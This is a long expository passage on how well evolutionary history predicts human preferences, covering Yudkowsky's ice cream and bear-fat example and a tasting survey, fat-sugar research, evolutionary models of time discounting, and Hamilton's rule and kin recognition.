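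The two tastes differ most in how easily they change. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* (2023) summarises an earlier review of studies on whether exposure to sweet food before birth or in the first months of life makes children eat more sweet food later. In 7 of the 10 studies in which researchers altered the diet, it made no difference. The reviewers thought the studies varied too much for a firm conclusion, but the results offer little support for the idea that children learn to like sweet food. The liking for salt appears later than the liking for sweetness in most babies, and in adults it shifts within months.

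The observer probably could not have predicted that, because evolutionary history supports opposite predictions about salt. One might argue that sugar is always worth having, so a fixed liking is good enough, whereas the supply of sodium varied so much between regions that it was better for people to settle for whatever their surroundings offered. But the need for sodium in dry inland country is at least as good an argument for a craving that grows when salt is scarce, which is what rats have. Evolutionary biologists can explain either the rat's craving or human contentment with scarce salt once they know which one occurred.

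## Fat with sugar, and why people make ice cream

An observer who correctly predicts that people enjoy sugar, fat and salt must still predict which food they will like best. A cook can mix the three in any proportion and serve the result hot or cold. Yudkowsky has long used ice cream as an example of a favourite food that nobody could have predicted. His original reason was wrong, but the example is more interesting without it.

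### How bear fat got into the argument

Yudkowsky used to say that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does. That would make ice cream a superstimulus.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called this clearly false. Human ancestors had honey and they had animal fat, and nothing stopped them from pouring one over the other. The commenter put honey at 82 percent sugar, animal fat at 100 percent fat with a trace of salt, and ice cream at roughly 20 percent sugar and 10 percent fat. Mixing honey and fat in two different proportions gives these figures:

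| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 20% | 10% | 0.08% |
| Half honey, half animal fat | 41% | 50% | 0.075% |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25% | 70% | 0.105% |

The half-and-half mixture of honey and fat has twice the sugar of ice cream and five times the fat, but very slightly less salt. The fattier mixture has more of all three than ice cream. Sugar provides about 4 kilocalories per gram and fat about 9, so the half-and-half mixture provides about 6 kilocalories per gram, while the sugar and fat in a gram of ice cream provide less than 2.

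Yudkowsky conceded the point, but he thought the analogy survived and had become more meaningful, if harder to explain to a general audience. People ended up preferring a food that didn't exist in the ancestral environment and lacks the vitamins and minerals that usually came with ancestral food. Ice cream resembles the things that were scarce, but people also want it cold rather than melted, which matches nothing obvious about how their ancestors lived. He concluded that the favourite "seems almost impossible to have called in advance by any simple means".

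This is a different argument from the one he started with. If ice cream were the most concentrated mixture of sugar and fat, an observer who worked out what people evolved to like could have roughly predicted it, by expecting them to make stronger versions of those foods. Honey on fat is more concentrated, but few people eat it. The commenter's figures therefore weaken ice cream as an example of a superstimulus, though they make it a better example of how people's ranking of foods can be unpredictable.

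Apparently the same commenter later wrote on LessWrong, half apologetically, that the honey and fat had been their idea, though they couldn't remember who had chosen a bear. Yudkowsky put the recipe in a tweet and then in the book, as the aliens' mistaken guess.

### Six people and a jar of bear fat

The guess is easy to test roughly. In November 2025 Signore Galilei bought bear fat and served it with local honey and salt flakes at Inkhaven, a residency for bloggers. The fat was rendered, not raw as in the book, because raw fat might have contained parasites. About ten people tried it on bread and crackers, and six of them rated in a survey how much they had enjoyed it and how much they enjoy ice cream, each out of ten.

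| Taster | Bear fat with honey and salt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Mean | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one liked them equally. The means are identical.

The blogger, who posts on LessWrong as aggliu, acknowledged this survey's weaknesses. The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat, and those who answered had stayed long enough to fill in a form. They were comparing something new they had just tasted with their memory of ice cream. The bear fat came with expensive honey and salt, while the ice cream they remembered may have been ordinary. The sample is also so small that one more score of 3 for the bear fat would have lowered its mean to 7.7.

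Yudkowsky suspected another bias. His first reaction was that the treat was not popular in supermarkets, so some of his admirers had probably called it delicious because they were determined to prove him wrong or had never liked ice cream much. The blogger replied that the most enthusiastic tasters seemed sincere and had gone back for more. Both could be right, since a person can enjoy a food partly because eating it is funny.

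Someone else proposed a better test. Two stalls in a public place where nobody knows the joke would give away food, one the best ice cream available and the other bear fat with honey and salt, and the longer queue would show which people preferred. A second reader objected that the queues would also depend on how the food looked and whether people thought it would be good for their status. Letting passers-by taste both before choosing a full helping could avoid this problem. The proposer was still extremely confident that ice cream would win, and that seems the more likely result.

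The survey is reasonable evidence for the weaker claim that people enjoy the bear fat. Nobody who answered gave it less than 7, and the blogger, who gave it 6 or 7, thought it would make a good appetiser but not a dessert. The aliens therefore seem to have been right that people would like it, but they were wrong to expect it to become a major treat. One reader of the blog pointed out that Yudkowsky never called the first part of their guess silly.

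Rankings based on a first taste may also be misleading. The writer Gwern, who was at the tasting and started eating the bear fat with a spoon, had earlier described a similar food in *Trying Pemmican*. Pemmican is dried meat pounded with fat and often flavoured with honey or berries, and polar explorers lived on it for months. Gwern bought a box of pemmican bars in 2021 and was unimpressed by the first one, but he enjoyed the next few more and more and began looking forward to each one. A second brand, which seemed to contain less fat, had a weaker effect on him. He thinks people must eat pemmican several times before the body connects its taste with the fat that follows. He agrees with Yudkowsky that human biology ought to make bear fat with honey addictive, but thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that people don't get hooked on such foods.

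This is one man's experience with a food he was curious about, and he didn't compare it with another food he ate equally often. But the explanation fits the experiment in which mice that couldn't taste sweetness learned to prefer the place where they had drunk sugar water. If the explanation is right, the survey may have underestimated how much people would like bear fat if they grew up eating it.

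### How much fat and sugar people like best

Optimal foraging theory predicts that animals will rank foods by how much energy they get per unit of handling time, which includes catching, opening and chewing the food. Phelan and Baker (1992) offered dishes of different seeds to old-field mice, which live mainly on seeds and fruit. When the mice had peanuts, they ate almost nothing else. Without peanuts they chose sunflower seeds, and they ate millet only when they had neither. This order matches the seeds' ranking by energy per unit of handling time.

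Anthropologists have had some success with the same rule in people. Kristen Hawkes and colleagues (1982) found that it accounted well for which animals and plants the Ache of Paraguay chose to collect in the forest. But the rule predicts what people do when food takes effort to get, more than how they rank foods. In a kitchen, all foods take about as long to eat, so the rule reduces to choosing the one with the most energy. On that basis, people should like honey on fat much more than ice cream.

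Among simple foods, energy density predicts liking. Gibson and Wardle (2003) found that four-year-olds preferred the fruits and vegetables with more energy per gram. In *Undervalued and Ignored*, Jeffrey Brunstrom and colleagues (2018) studied adults and a wider range of foods, from cucumber at 0.1 kilocalories per gram to chocolate at 5.3, and found that they also tended to prefer the more energy-dense foods. But they argued that people undervalue the energy in the densest foods. If so, the observer's rule works for foods like those of the ancestral environment but becomes unreliable for the richer ones invented since.

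Adam Drewnowski and M. R. C. Greenwood (1983) tested fat and sugar together in *Cream and Sugar*. They made 20 drinks by combining five dairy bases with four levels of sugar. The bases ranged from skimmed milk to heavy cream with added oil, which was about half fat. People liked the drinks more as the sugar increased, up to a point, and then liked them less. They liked fat and sugar together more than either alone. When Drewnowski and colleagues (1985) repeated the procedure with people of different weights, they estimated that people of normal weight would most like a drink with about 20 percent fat and less than 10 percent sugar. Obese people preferred more fat and even less sugar.

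So the observer would be wrong to expect people to like the most concentrated mixture best. A mixture of half honey and half fat has more than twice as much fat as the favourite drink and at least four times as much sugar. But people may judge a solid food differently from a drink. The favourite drink also doesn't match ice cream very well. The commenter who corrected Yudkowsky cited an experiment in which the best-liked ice cream had about 15 percent fat and 15 percent sugar.

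In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (2018), Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues had volunteers in a brain scanner bid real money for pictured snacks. Some snacks contained mostly fat, some mostly carbohydrate (sugar or starch), and some both. The researchers matched the three groups for calories, familiarity and how much people liked them. The volunteers still bid more for the snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate, and these also produced a stronger response in brain regions involved in valuing rewards.

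People said they liked the three kinds of snack equally, yet they bid more for one of them. This is a problem for anyone trying to predict a ranking, because an observer who predicted the ratings correctly and expected the bids to follow them would have been wrong.

Perszyk and colleagues (2021) repeated the auction with 60 Americans, half of them of healthy weight and half overweight or obese. The people of healthy weight again bid most for the combined snacks, but the heavier group did not. People paid less for foods with more energy per gram, apparently because those foods are cheap in American shops and the volunteers knew it. So this laboratory measure of what people want partly reflected shop prices, which nobody could infer from evolutionary history.

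In an online study, Peter Rogers and colleagues (2024) split 224 people into three groups. Each group rated a set of foods that differed mainly in energy density, in how processed they were, or in the balance between carbohydrate and fat. People preferred foods with similar amounts of energy from carbohydrate and fat, and foods with a strong taste. These two qualities and the amount of fibre together accounted for 56 percent of the variation in liking. Neither energy density nor processing made people like a food more.

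This result favours ice cream. By the commenter's figures, about 53 percent of the energy in its fat and sugar comes from fat, close to an even split. For half honey and half animal fat, the share is 73 percent. An observer who knew this result would choose ice cream over the aliens' recipe, or would at least add much more honey to the recipe. But the dairy drinks suggest the opposite, because the favourite drink got most of its energy from fat. People liked fat and sugar together in all the experiments, but the proportions they preferred varied.

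Rogers and colleagues suggest that people like balanced foods because they are less filling per calorie. That could have helped ancestors who needed to store energy before a lean season. It would also explain the common complaint that a few bites of the bear fat are delicious but half a cup would make you feel sick. Explorers valued pemmican on sledge journeys because a small lump was so filling, but that would make it a poor dessert, since people eat dessert when they are already full.

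Breast milk suggests an evolutionary explanation for the balance of fat and sugar in ice cream, but the explanation is easy to invent once you know the answer, so it is weak evidence that the observer could have predicted that balance. Few wild foods are rich in both sugar and fat. Breast milk contains both, and slightly more than half of the energy from its fat and sugar comes from fat, which is very close to the balance in ice cream. One might argue that mammals should therefore like best the mixture on which they were raised. Seals would be a natural comparison, because their milk is extremely fatty and has almost no sugar. But the seals that researchers have examined also lack a working sweet receptor, so their indifference to sweet foods would prove little about the effect of milk.

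### Why cold?

Yudkowsky treats ice cream's coldness as the detail nobody would have guessed, and forum commenters have tried to explain it. One suggested that people evolved to reject food that is too sweet, and that chilling bypasses this defence. Melted ice cream and lukewarm cola both taste too sweet, but the body absorbs as much sugar from them as from the cold versions. The commenter thought the bubbles in cola might work the same way. Another reader thought that cold and bubbles just distract people from the sweetness.

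The first half of this, that cold food tastes less sweet, is well supported. Karel Talavera and colleagues (2005) showed that a protein taste cells use to signal sweetness responds more strongly as it warms, and that mice's nerves responded more to sugar at 35°C than at 15°C. It is less clear why people would have evolved to reject very sweet food, when newborns drink more of a sugar solution the stronger it is. One commenter suggested that this aversion protects against obesity and diabetes, but few human ancestors can have had enough sugar to develop either.

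*Cold Pleasure* (Eccles et al., 2013) proposes a different explanation. Cooling the mouth relieves thirst, and people find cold water more thirst-quenching than warm. Human ancestors lived in the tropics, where thirst was a constant problem, so people may enjoy a cold mouth even though they dislike cold skin. An observer who knew this could have predicted that people would enjoy cold drinks, but a taste for cold fat would have been harder to predict. The explanation isn't a novel prediction, since it came long after everyone knew that people like ice cream, but it makes the cold look less arbitrary than Yudkowsky suggests.

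### Cows, bears and freezers

Several critics think the aliens should have ruled out bear fat without considering its taste. People will mass-produce what they can produce cheaply, and bears are terrible livestock because they are dangerous, hard to fence in and slow to breed, and don't live in herds. They also eat some meat, which is wasteful because only about a tenth of the energy in food is passed on at each step up the food chain. Feeding plants to a cow is more efficient, and milking the cow instead of killing it is more efficient still. Sugar is cheaper from plants than from bees. One critic thought the aliens would change their answer from bear fat and honey to cream and plant sugar after five minutes of this reasoning.

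The same critic added two reasons that concern the eater. Raw meat that might carry parasites disgusts people unless they have learned to trust it. People also struggle to digest a lump of pure fat, whereas the fat in cream is already in tiny droplets surrounded by water, so it disperses in the stomach. The critic dared readers to eat 1,000 kilocalories of rendered fat. One replied that he had often drunk 150 millilitres of olive oil, which has more calories than that, and was fine if he took 45 minutes over it.

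These arguments about the cost of farming explain why shops don't sell bear fat, but not why they sell so much more ice cream than sweetened lard. Farmers raise enormous numbers of pigs and cattle, and the fat is cheap. Another commenter pointed out that a company could easily mass-produce lard or beef fat with honey and salt, yet people buy ice cream. aggliu considered selling jars of beef fat with honey and salt and thought many people would enjoy it, but expected it to be very hard to market. A reader who cooks with beef fat warned that it is waxy at room temperature and recommended duck fat. Predicting that people would choose ice cream over sweetened lard still requires knowing which tastes and textures they like.

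The aliens may have been less wrong than they seem. Without the requirements that the fat be raw, pure and from a bear, their recipe is close to maple-glazed bacon, which is popular and mass-produced. Readers also mentioned Peking duck, honey-baked ham, and an Alpine sandwich of lard, honey and chestnuts. The ham is a weak example, since it is only about 6 percent fat and 4 percent sugar. The target is also broader than ice cream, since people buy milkshakes, gelato, frozen yoghurt and soft serve, and a prediction of any of these would surely count as nearly right. One commenter thought it would be hard to predict which of them would sell best, but wondered whether that was because of human desires or accidents of history and culture.

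The history of ice cream supports the second possibility. For a long time it was a luxury, because it required sugar, cream and a supply of ice in summer. In 1851 Jacob Fussell, a Baltimore milk dealer who had more cream than he could sell, began making ice cream in bulk and selling it cheaply. Mechanical refrigeration later brought it into ordinary homes. Ice cream went from a luxury to a common food in that time, although human tastes can hardly have changed.

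People who side with Yudkowsky reply that the farming argument relies on hindsight and needs far more information than the aliens have. The critic admitted that he had not worked from first principles. He argued from present conditions, saying that cream is now cheaper than bear fat and easier to digest, and he had learned about digestion by eating too much oil. He added that aliens who had travelled all this way would abduct a few people and feed them fat instead of speculating. That would probably work, but the aliens would be observing human tastes rather than inferring them from evolution.

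More generally, he thinks that evolution gives people only a starting point and that experience can quickly change what they want. He reports that he lost his desire for sweets after eating far too many of them. Gwern, by contrast, grew fonder of pemmican. Neither case proves much alone, but people do generally come to dislike foods that have made them ill. As with salt, what people want depends on their own diet as well as their ancestors'.

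### If people could eat anything

One reader noticed that the tasting could support the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion. Suppose people like bear fat with honey more than ice cream, and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm. As people became richer and more capable, they would overcome that obstacle and switch to bear fat, which is what the aliens predicted. More power would then make people more predictable, whereas Yudkowsky argues that it makes a creature less predictable. He expects a creature with few options to look as though it wants what its training rewarded, and to reveal its stranger preferences only when it has the power to satisfy them.

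The logic is sound, but the supposition is doubtful. A small jar of bear fat costs 8 dollars plus postage, so anyone in a rich country could buy it as an occasional treat, but hardly anyone does. This doesn't show that people would dislike it, because most have never thought of trying it. The supposition has some support in the case of pemmican. According to *Trying Pemmican*, the price of one bar would buy two gallons of ice cream, and Gwern, who had come to look forward to the bars, expected to stop buying them as beef became more expensive.

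The reader who raised the objection also answered it. Bear fat with honey is surely not the best possible food. People who could engineer any food, and alter their own taste buds, would probably end up with something much odder than bear fat or ice cream. They might even give up physical food for simulated meals. Those who insist on natural food might eat animals that had evolved rapidly in surroundings designed to make them as tasty as possible. Another reader doubted that people who insist on natural food would accept such animals as natural. The first reader replied that these people already eat selectively bred livestock.

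People have already taken some steps toward simulated meals, though nobody can check a forecast about them. Yudkowsky mentions ice cream made with allulose, a sweetener with very little energy, instead of sugar, and sucralose replaces sugar in diet drinks. Many people also take drugs such as semaglutide, which reduce their appetite and often their interest in rich food. An observer who knew only that energy had been scarce would have expected people with money to buy more of it, and probably wouldn't have guessed that many would pay extra to consume less energy.

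## Patience: a preference predicted as a number

An observer could predict that people like sugar, but not how strongly. For patience, evolutionary theorists have derived a number, so the error in their prediction can be measured. The number is a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit must grow to make up for a year's wait, and less patient people have higher rates. A person who is indifferent between 100 apples now and 120 apples in a year has a discount rate of 20 percent.

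### A mother, a daughter and a factor of two

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers derives a rate of time preference from two facts about human reproduction: a child inherits half of each parent's genes, and a generation lasts a little under 30 years. He assumes that natural selection has reached a point where no mutation making people more or less patient could still spread. People should then be indifferent between any two options that pass on their genes equally well.

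Suppose a 28-year-old mother has some spare grain. She can eat it, or plant it and build up a larger store for her newborn daughter to use at 28. The mother now and the daughter then are the same age, so they have the same prospects of surviving and having more children, and a meal does each of them the same amount of good. But any particular gene of the mother's has only a one-in-two chance of being in the daughter. A gene for saving therefore breaks even only if the daughter receives twice what her mother gave up. To double in 28 years, the store has to grow by about 2.5 percent a year. In general,

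$$i = \frac{\ln 2}{T} + \rho,$$

where *i* is the yearly rate, *T* is the length of a generation and *ρ* is the growth rate of the population. Population growth matters because one descendant is a smaller share of a larger population. Rogers sets it at zero, since human numbers hardly grew for most of prehistory. He takes a generation of 28.9 years from Taiwanese records of 1906, which gives 2.4 percent. He also expects people to borrow and lend until the market rate matches their own, so he predicts a long-term interest rate, after inflation, of about 2 percent. He considers this to be in reasonable agreement with the facts.

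The derivation requires that birth and death rates be constant, that a daughter be as well off at any given age as her mother was at that age, and that the daughter be certain to receive the benefit. Mothers must also make some such transfers, because otherwise the rate at which they would break even has no effect on the market.

The economists Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, argue that these conditions will usually fail. A woman who has a daughter at 20 and saves for the daughter's twentieth year needs her savings to double in 20 years, which takes 3.5 percent a year. A woman who has a daughter at 30 has 30 years to double her savings, so she needs only 2.3 percent. If the market offers both women 2.5 percent, the first should save nothing for this purpose, and the second should keep saving until her daughter is richer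 than she was, which contradicts the assumption that mother and daughter are equally well off.

In Robson and Szentes's example, parents provide for their children, but the children use the help at a younger age than the parents were when they gave it. The interest rate then depends on how much survival at each age improves with food, which is not in Rogers's formula. Robson and Szentes accept his general method and agree that sharing half one's genes with a child matters, but they conclude that no particular interest rate follows.

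### Deaths that come all at once

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, ask how a person should weigh having a child now against having more children later. In the simplest case, selection favours a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the population growth rate, because someone who delays may die first, and other people's descendants multiply in the meantime. Estimates based on modern hunter-gatherers put yearly death rates in the human past between 1 percent for ten-year-olds and 4 percent for sixty-year-olds, with population growth near zero. The yearly discount rate should therefore be between 1 and 4 percent. Robson and Samuelson compare this with estimates for modern people as high as 12 to 20 percent.

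They suggest that the gap exists because many of our ancestors died in epidemics, droughts and other disasters that struck whole populations. In an invented example, 2 percent of people die in an ordinary year, but about once in fifty years a disaster kills two thirds of everyone, whatever their age. The average death rate is about 3.3 percent. If people faced that risk independently, and the population was stable in the long run, selection would favour a discount rate of 3.3 percent. With the disasters, it favours about 4.2 percent. A disaster kills the same share of every family, so it doesn't change which families are ahead. But to recover from the disasters, the population has to grow by about 2.2 percent a year between them, and anyone who delays having children falls behind that growth. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Jason Collins, who writes about economics and evolution, gives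 an extreme example in which a population will either double every year or die out completely. Patience makes no difference if it dies out, so people should discount as though the doubling were certain.

Robson and Samuelson conclude that rates above the simple sum are no puzzle if such disasters happened. Disasters would raise the rate, as they say, but the size of the increase is harder to explain. When disasters strike all ages equally, the discount rate in their model equals the growth rate in ordinary years plus the death rate in ordinary years, and the number of children women can have limits that growth. Present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by a little over 2 percent a year. A discount rate of 12 percent would require growth of about 10 percent a year, and no human population could double every seven years. Disasters might add two or three percentage points to the discount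 rate, which is too little to explain a rate of 12 percent.

The pattern of discounting also depends on the kind of disaster. Robson and Samuelson find that discount rates fall with age if survival varies from year to year somewhat differently at each age. If the variation instead affects newborns differently depending on their parents' age, the rates rise. An observer would need to know a lot about prehistoric epidemics to choose between these predictions.

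### Patience at different ages

Rogers also calculated how patience should change over a lifetime. In this fuller model, a delayed benefit goes to whichever family member, the original investor or a descendant, would gain the most from it reproductively. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah and a standard table of death rates, he considered a 20-year-old woman offered help that would improve her chances of survival at 40. She should discount the first ten years of the delay at 5 to 6 percent a year and the next ten at about 1 percent, which makes the offer worth about half as much to her as the same help today. Help at 20 is worth more because she still has nearly all of her children to come, and by 40 she can expect few more.

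Rogers predicts that young adults will be the least patient and that older adults will be more patient. He expects children below their teens to be very patient about delays of five to ten years, because a ten-year-old has little to gain reproductively from help that arrives before she can have children. He also predicts that people of every age will discount the very distant future at about 2 percent. The death rate makes almost no difference to these predictions. Rogers got nearly the same curve with life expectancies of 20 and 80, because a stable population with more deaths must also have more births, and these make a later benefit more valuable.

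Other evolutionary models make different predictions from Rogers's about the young and the old. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped, with the youngest and oldest people the least patient. Robson and Samuelson would expect the same, because small children and the elderly are the most likely to die, although they add that old people who can help their grandchildren may be more patient. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, find that the young may well be "too impatient" and the old "too patient". Rogers cites the common observation that some people live as if there were no tomorrow and applies it to young adults, whereas Robson and Samuelson apply it to young children.

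### What people's choices imply

These predictions would be easy to check if people had a discount rate that researchers could measure. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, collected all the estimates they could find. The yearly rates ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity, and most were high. Newer studies agreed with each other no better than older ones. The examples below come from their review. The figures for hypothetical money use continuous compounding, so $15 grows to $50 in a year at a rate of 120 percent.

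| Choice | Yearly discount rate it implies |
|---|---|
| Accepting a riskier job for higher pay | 1 to 14% |
| Saving over a lifetime | 4 to 14% |
| Buying a cheap air conditioner that uses more electricity | 17 to 20% |
| Taking $15 now or more money in ten years (hypothetical) | 19% |
| Buying a cheap freezer that uses more electricity | 138% |
| Taking $15 now or more money in a month (hypothetical) | 345% |

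One of the better studies looked at a real decision involving large sums. When the US armed forces were shrinking, they offered more than 60,000 people a choice between a lump sum and yearly payments. For example, a mid-ranking enlisted member with nine years' service could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The yearly payments were the better choice for anyone with a discount rate below about 17.5 percent, and interest rates were then about 7 percent. Over half of the officers and over 90 percent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum.

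A small change in the question can greatly change the answer. When researchers asked people what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which implies a rate of about 15 percent. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, which implies a rate of 2.3 percent. This is almost exactly Rogers's figure, though surely by coincidence.

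Frederick and colleagues think most of these studies measure other things along with patience. People may expect inflation or doubt that the delayed money will arrive. They may also expect to be richer later and need the money less. Nearly all of these expectations and doubts push the estimates up, and Frederick and colleagues suspect that without them many choices would imply much lower rates, possibly zero. So the high estimates don't refute a prediction of 2.5 percent, but they offer it little support either.

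*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri 2022), the largest recent comparison, tested 13,629 people in 61 countries, using local currencies. One question, as given in Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World*, was whether people would rather have $500 today or $550 in twelve months. Anyone who takes the $500 is discounting at 10 percent or more a year, about four times Rogers's rate, and people in many countries often took it. Departures from constant discounting were also common across the sample. Poorer groups did not differ significantly from richer ones, but choices did vary with a country's inequality and its wider financial circumstances. This suggests that some features of human patience are widespread, but that predicting how patient a particular population is would require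 knowing about its economy as well as its evolutionary history.

### Why today is different

If a person's discount rate were constant, each extra day of waiting would reduce a reward's value by the same proportion. But many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days and also prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which no constant rate allows. Pigeons reverse their preferences in a similar way when the reward is food. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting because a hyperbolic curve such as 1/(1 + *αt*), where *t* is the delay and *α* sets the steepness, fits the choices better than a constant rate.

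The steep part of the curve is short. When Frederick and colleagues left out studies that covered a year or less, the estimated rates no longer fell as the delay grew. Daniel Read (2001) questioned whether people discount the near future at a higher rate at all. He asked people about a delay of 24 months and about the three eight-month periods within it. They discounted the three periods about equally, but the combined discount was larger than the one for the whole 24 months. Perhaps people discount more when they consider a delay in short pieces.

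Rogers's discount rates fall as the delay grows, as do some of Robson and Samuelson's, but neither model can explain the reversal, because the rate in both depends mainly on the person's age. The thirtieth and thirty-first days from now are the same two days of a woman's life whether she considers them today or in a month, so she has no reason to change her mind about them.

Peter Sozou (1998) offered an explanation that does fit, based on the risk that a reward will disappear. Suppose an animal has stored some food and doesn't know whether thieves are common in the area. The store is equally likely to be in a safe place, where it has a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, or in a dangerous one, where the chance is 20 percent. The risk of losing the food on the first day is 10.5 percent, so 100 nuts now are better than 110 tomorrow. But if the food is still there after 30 days, the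 place is almost certainly safe, and the risk of waiting one more day is only about 1 percent. So the animal should prefer 110 nuts on day 31 to 100 on day 30. An animal that kept learning would still prefer to wait when day 30 came. This isn't a serious problem for the theory, because the experiments mostly ask people both questions on the same day and don't bring them back a month later to see whether they change their minds.

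A Dutch experiment gives the idea some support. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995) offered people 100 florins immediately or 110 florins in a month, and 82 percent took the immediate money. When each option became a 50 percent chance of the same sum, only 39 percent chose the immediate one. Part of the attraction of immediate money seems to be its certainty. In a related model by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, a reward may also arrive early, and the creatures do change their minds as it approaches.

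Robson and Samuelson object that these models assume selection maximizes total food, when they should assume it maximizes descendants. They also prefer to treat risk as part of the options people face, and to assume that selection built it into people's preferences only if nothing simpler explains their behaviour.

Choices about money may also be a poor measure of a preference that evolved long before money existed. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, had students divide tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. On the earlier date, the students gave themselves less immediate work than they had planned. In similar choices about money, they showed little preference for the present.

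### Prediction or fit

Everyone who worked on these models already knew roughly what interest rates were. The biologist Ronald Fisher had shown by 1930 that people's discount rate should match the population growth rate, but he saw that this didn't fit actual interest rates. According to Collins's *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, Fisher remarked that even thinly settled countries grow more slowly than money earns interest. In 1990 Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart also concluded that the discount rate should equal the growth rate, which was close to zero for most of human history. Gordon Getty had argued for one divided by the length of a generation, or about 3.5 percent. Rogers's answer lies between these, and real interest rates have varied enough over time that either his figure or Getty's could be counted as a success.

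In Rogers's favour, he could adjust almost nothing in his calculation. A child's relatedness to its parent is fixed, and changing the generation from 25 to 30 years only lowers the answer from 2.8 to 2.3 percent. But he chose to compare that answer with interest rates, which also depend on how productive investments are and who can borrow. If he had compared it with the high discount rates that experimenters infer from people's choices, he would have found a large discrepancy, as Robson and Samuelson did with theirs. Their account of disasters is a reasonable explanation but not a novel prediction, because they began with the discrepancy and looked for something that would reduce it.

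The age predictions are closer to novel. Rogers already knew of studies in which students seemed impatient and people near retirement seemed patient, so those two groups were a weak test. His prediction that children are patient is riskier, because most people would guess that children are impatient, and the U-shaped models imply the same. A researcher could ask eleven-year-olds to choose between something now and something better at eighteen, although their answers would also depend on whether they trusted adults to keep the promise.

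## Kinship and moral rules

People want things for others as well as for themselves, and they think some acts right and others wrong. Darwin argued in *Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human, but that its conscience might differ from a human one. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

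Darwin made an early attempt to infer a species' morality from its way of life. Worker bees drive their brothers out of the hive in autumn, and he imagined the same habit in a creature that can remember and reflect. In his account, an animal that gives in to hunger and neglects a companion later feels regret, because the hunger has passed and is hard to recall while the social instinct is always present. Once the animal has language, the group's opinion adds to the pressure, and habit strengthens the instinct further. This process doesn't determine which acts the social instinct favours, so a reflective bee might feel guilty about having spared a brother.

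The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution. Darwin replied in a later edition that he doubted this, because many human peoples limit their numbers by killing baby girls. If Sidgwick was right, and intelligence itself changes what a creature thinks right, an observer who knew only how the creature's ancestors lived would get its morality wrong. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, complained that the example reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin answered that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. This explanation is incomplete, because natural selection doesn't generally favour what is good for a community. For example, when Michael Wade selected groups of flour beetles for small population size, the beetles ate more of one another's young.

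### Whom selection favours helping

The biologist William Hamilton filled much of this gap in 1964. A gene can spread by making its bearer help others who carry the same gene, even if the bearer has fewer offspring as a result. Hamilton's rule gives the condition for this:

$$rb > c.$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the number the other individual gains. Relatedness, *r*, is the share of genes the two have in common through recent ancestors. It is one half for full siblings and for a parent and child. Rogers derived his discount rate from this same value.

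In an invented example, a woman who shares her food in a hard winter can expect to have 0.2 fewer children later. Hamilton's rule gives the smallest benefit to the recipient that would allow a gene for sharing to spread.

| Person in need | Relatedness | Extra children the food must bring that person |
|---|---|---|
| Full sister | 1/2 | more than 0.4 |
| Half-sister or niece | 1/4 | more than 0.8 |
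| First cousin | 1/8 | more than 1.6 |
| Stranger | 0 | no number is enough |

If the food would bring the other person 0.5 extra children, selection favours sharing it with a full sister and nobody else in the table. The rule also explains the bees' behaviour. By autumn a male bee has almost no chance of mating, so feeding him produces hardly any offspring, however closely he is related to the workers. The honey he would eat can keep the rest of the hive alive through the winter.

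An observer who knew Hamilton's rule could correctly predict that people care more about close relatives than about distant ones, but this was common knowledge long before Hamilton published the rule in 1964. The rule also does not explain how people recognize their relatives.

### How to recognise a brother

People can't perceive genetic relatedness directly, so they have to rely on signs of it. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) argue that people can't simply learn from experience which signs to trust, because a child would already have to know who its siblings are to discover that a sign goes with being a sibling. They conclude that selection must have built in a response to signs that were reliable proxies for relatedness in the ancestral environment.

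People need to recognise their siblings both to help them and to avoid having children with them. Many harmful genes do damage only when a child inherits two copies. Suppose one of your parents carries a single copy of a rare gene like this. You and your brother each have a one-in-two chance of inheriting it, and if you both did, a child you had together would have a one-in-four chance of getting two copies. The overall risk is therefore one in sixteen, compared with close to zero with an unrelated partner.

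In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood feel an aversion to sex with each other. Sigmund Freud, by contrast, thought that a person's first sexual desires are incestuous and that only later prohibitions suppress them. Both wrote decades before anyone collected the evidence that anthropologists now cite, so Westermarck's idea has a good claim to be a novel prediction. It was hard to test because most children who grow up together are also related.

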